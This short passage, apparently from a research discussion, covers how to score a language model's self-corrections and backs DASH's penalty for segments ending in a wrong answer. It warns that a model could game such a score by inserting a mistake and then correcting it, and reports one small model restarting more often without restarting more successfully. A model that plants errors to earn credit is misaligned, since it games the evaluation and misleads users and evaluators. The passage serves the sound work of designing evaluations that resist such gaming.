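The credit for a retraction should shrink with the amount of text between the error and the correction, because a user may act on the first answer and stop reading. It should also depend on whether the final answer is correct. A model should get no credit for writing "wait" and replacing a correct answer with a wrong one, and DASH's penalty for segments that end in a wrong answer is the right approach here.

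A reply that retracts a mistake still has to score below one that is correct from the start. Otherwise a model could score just as well by inserting a mistake and then correcting it. Training on examples of restarts has already made one small model restart more often without making its restarts more successful.
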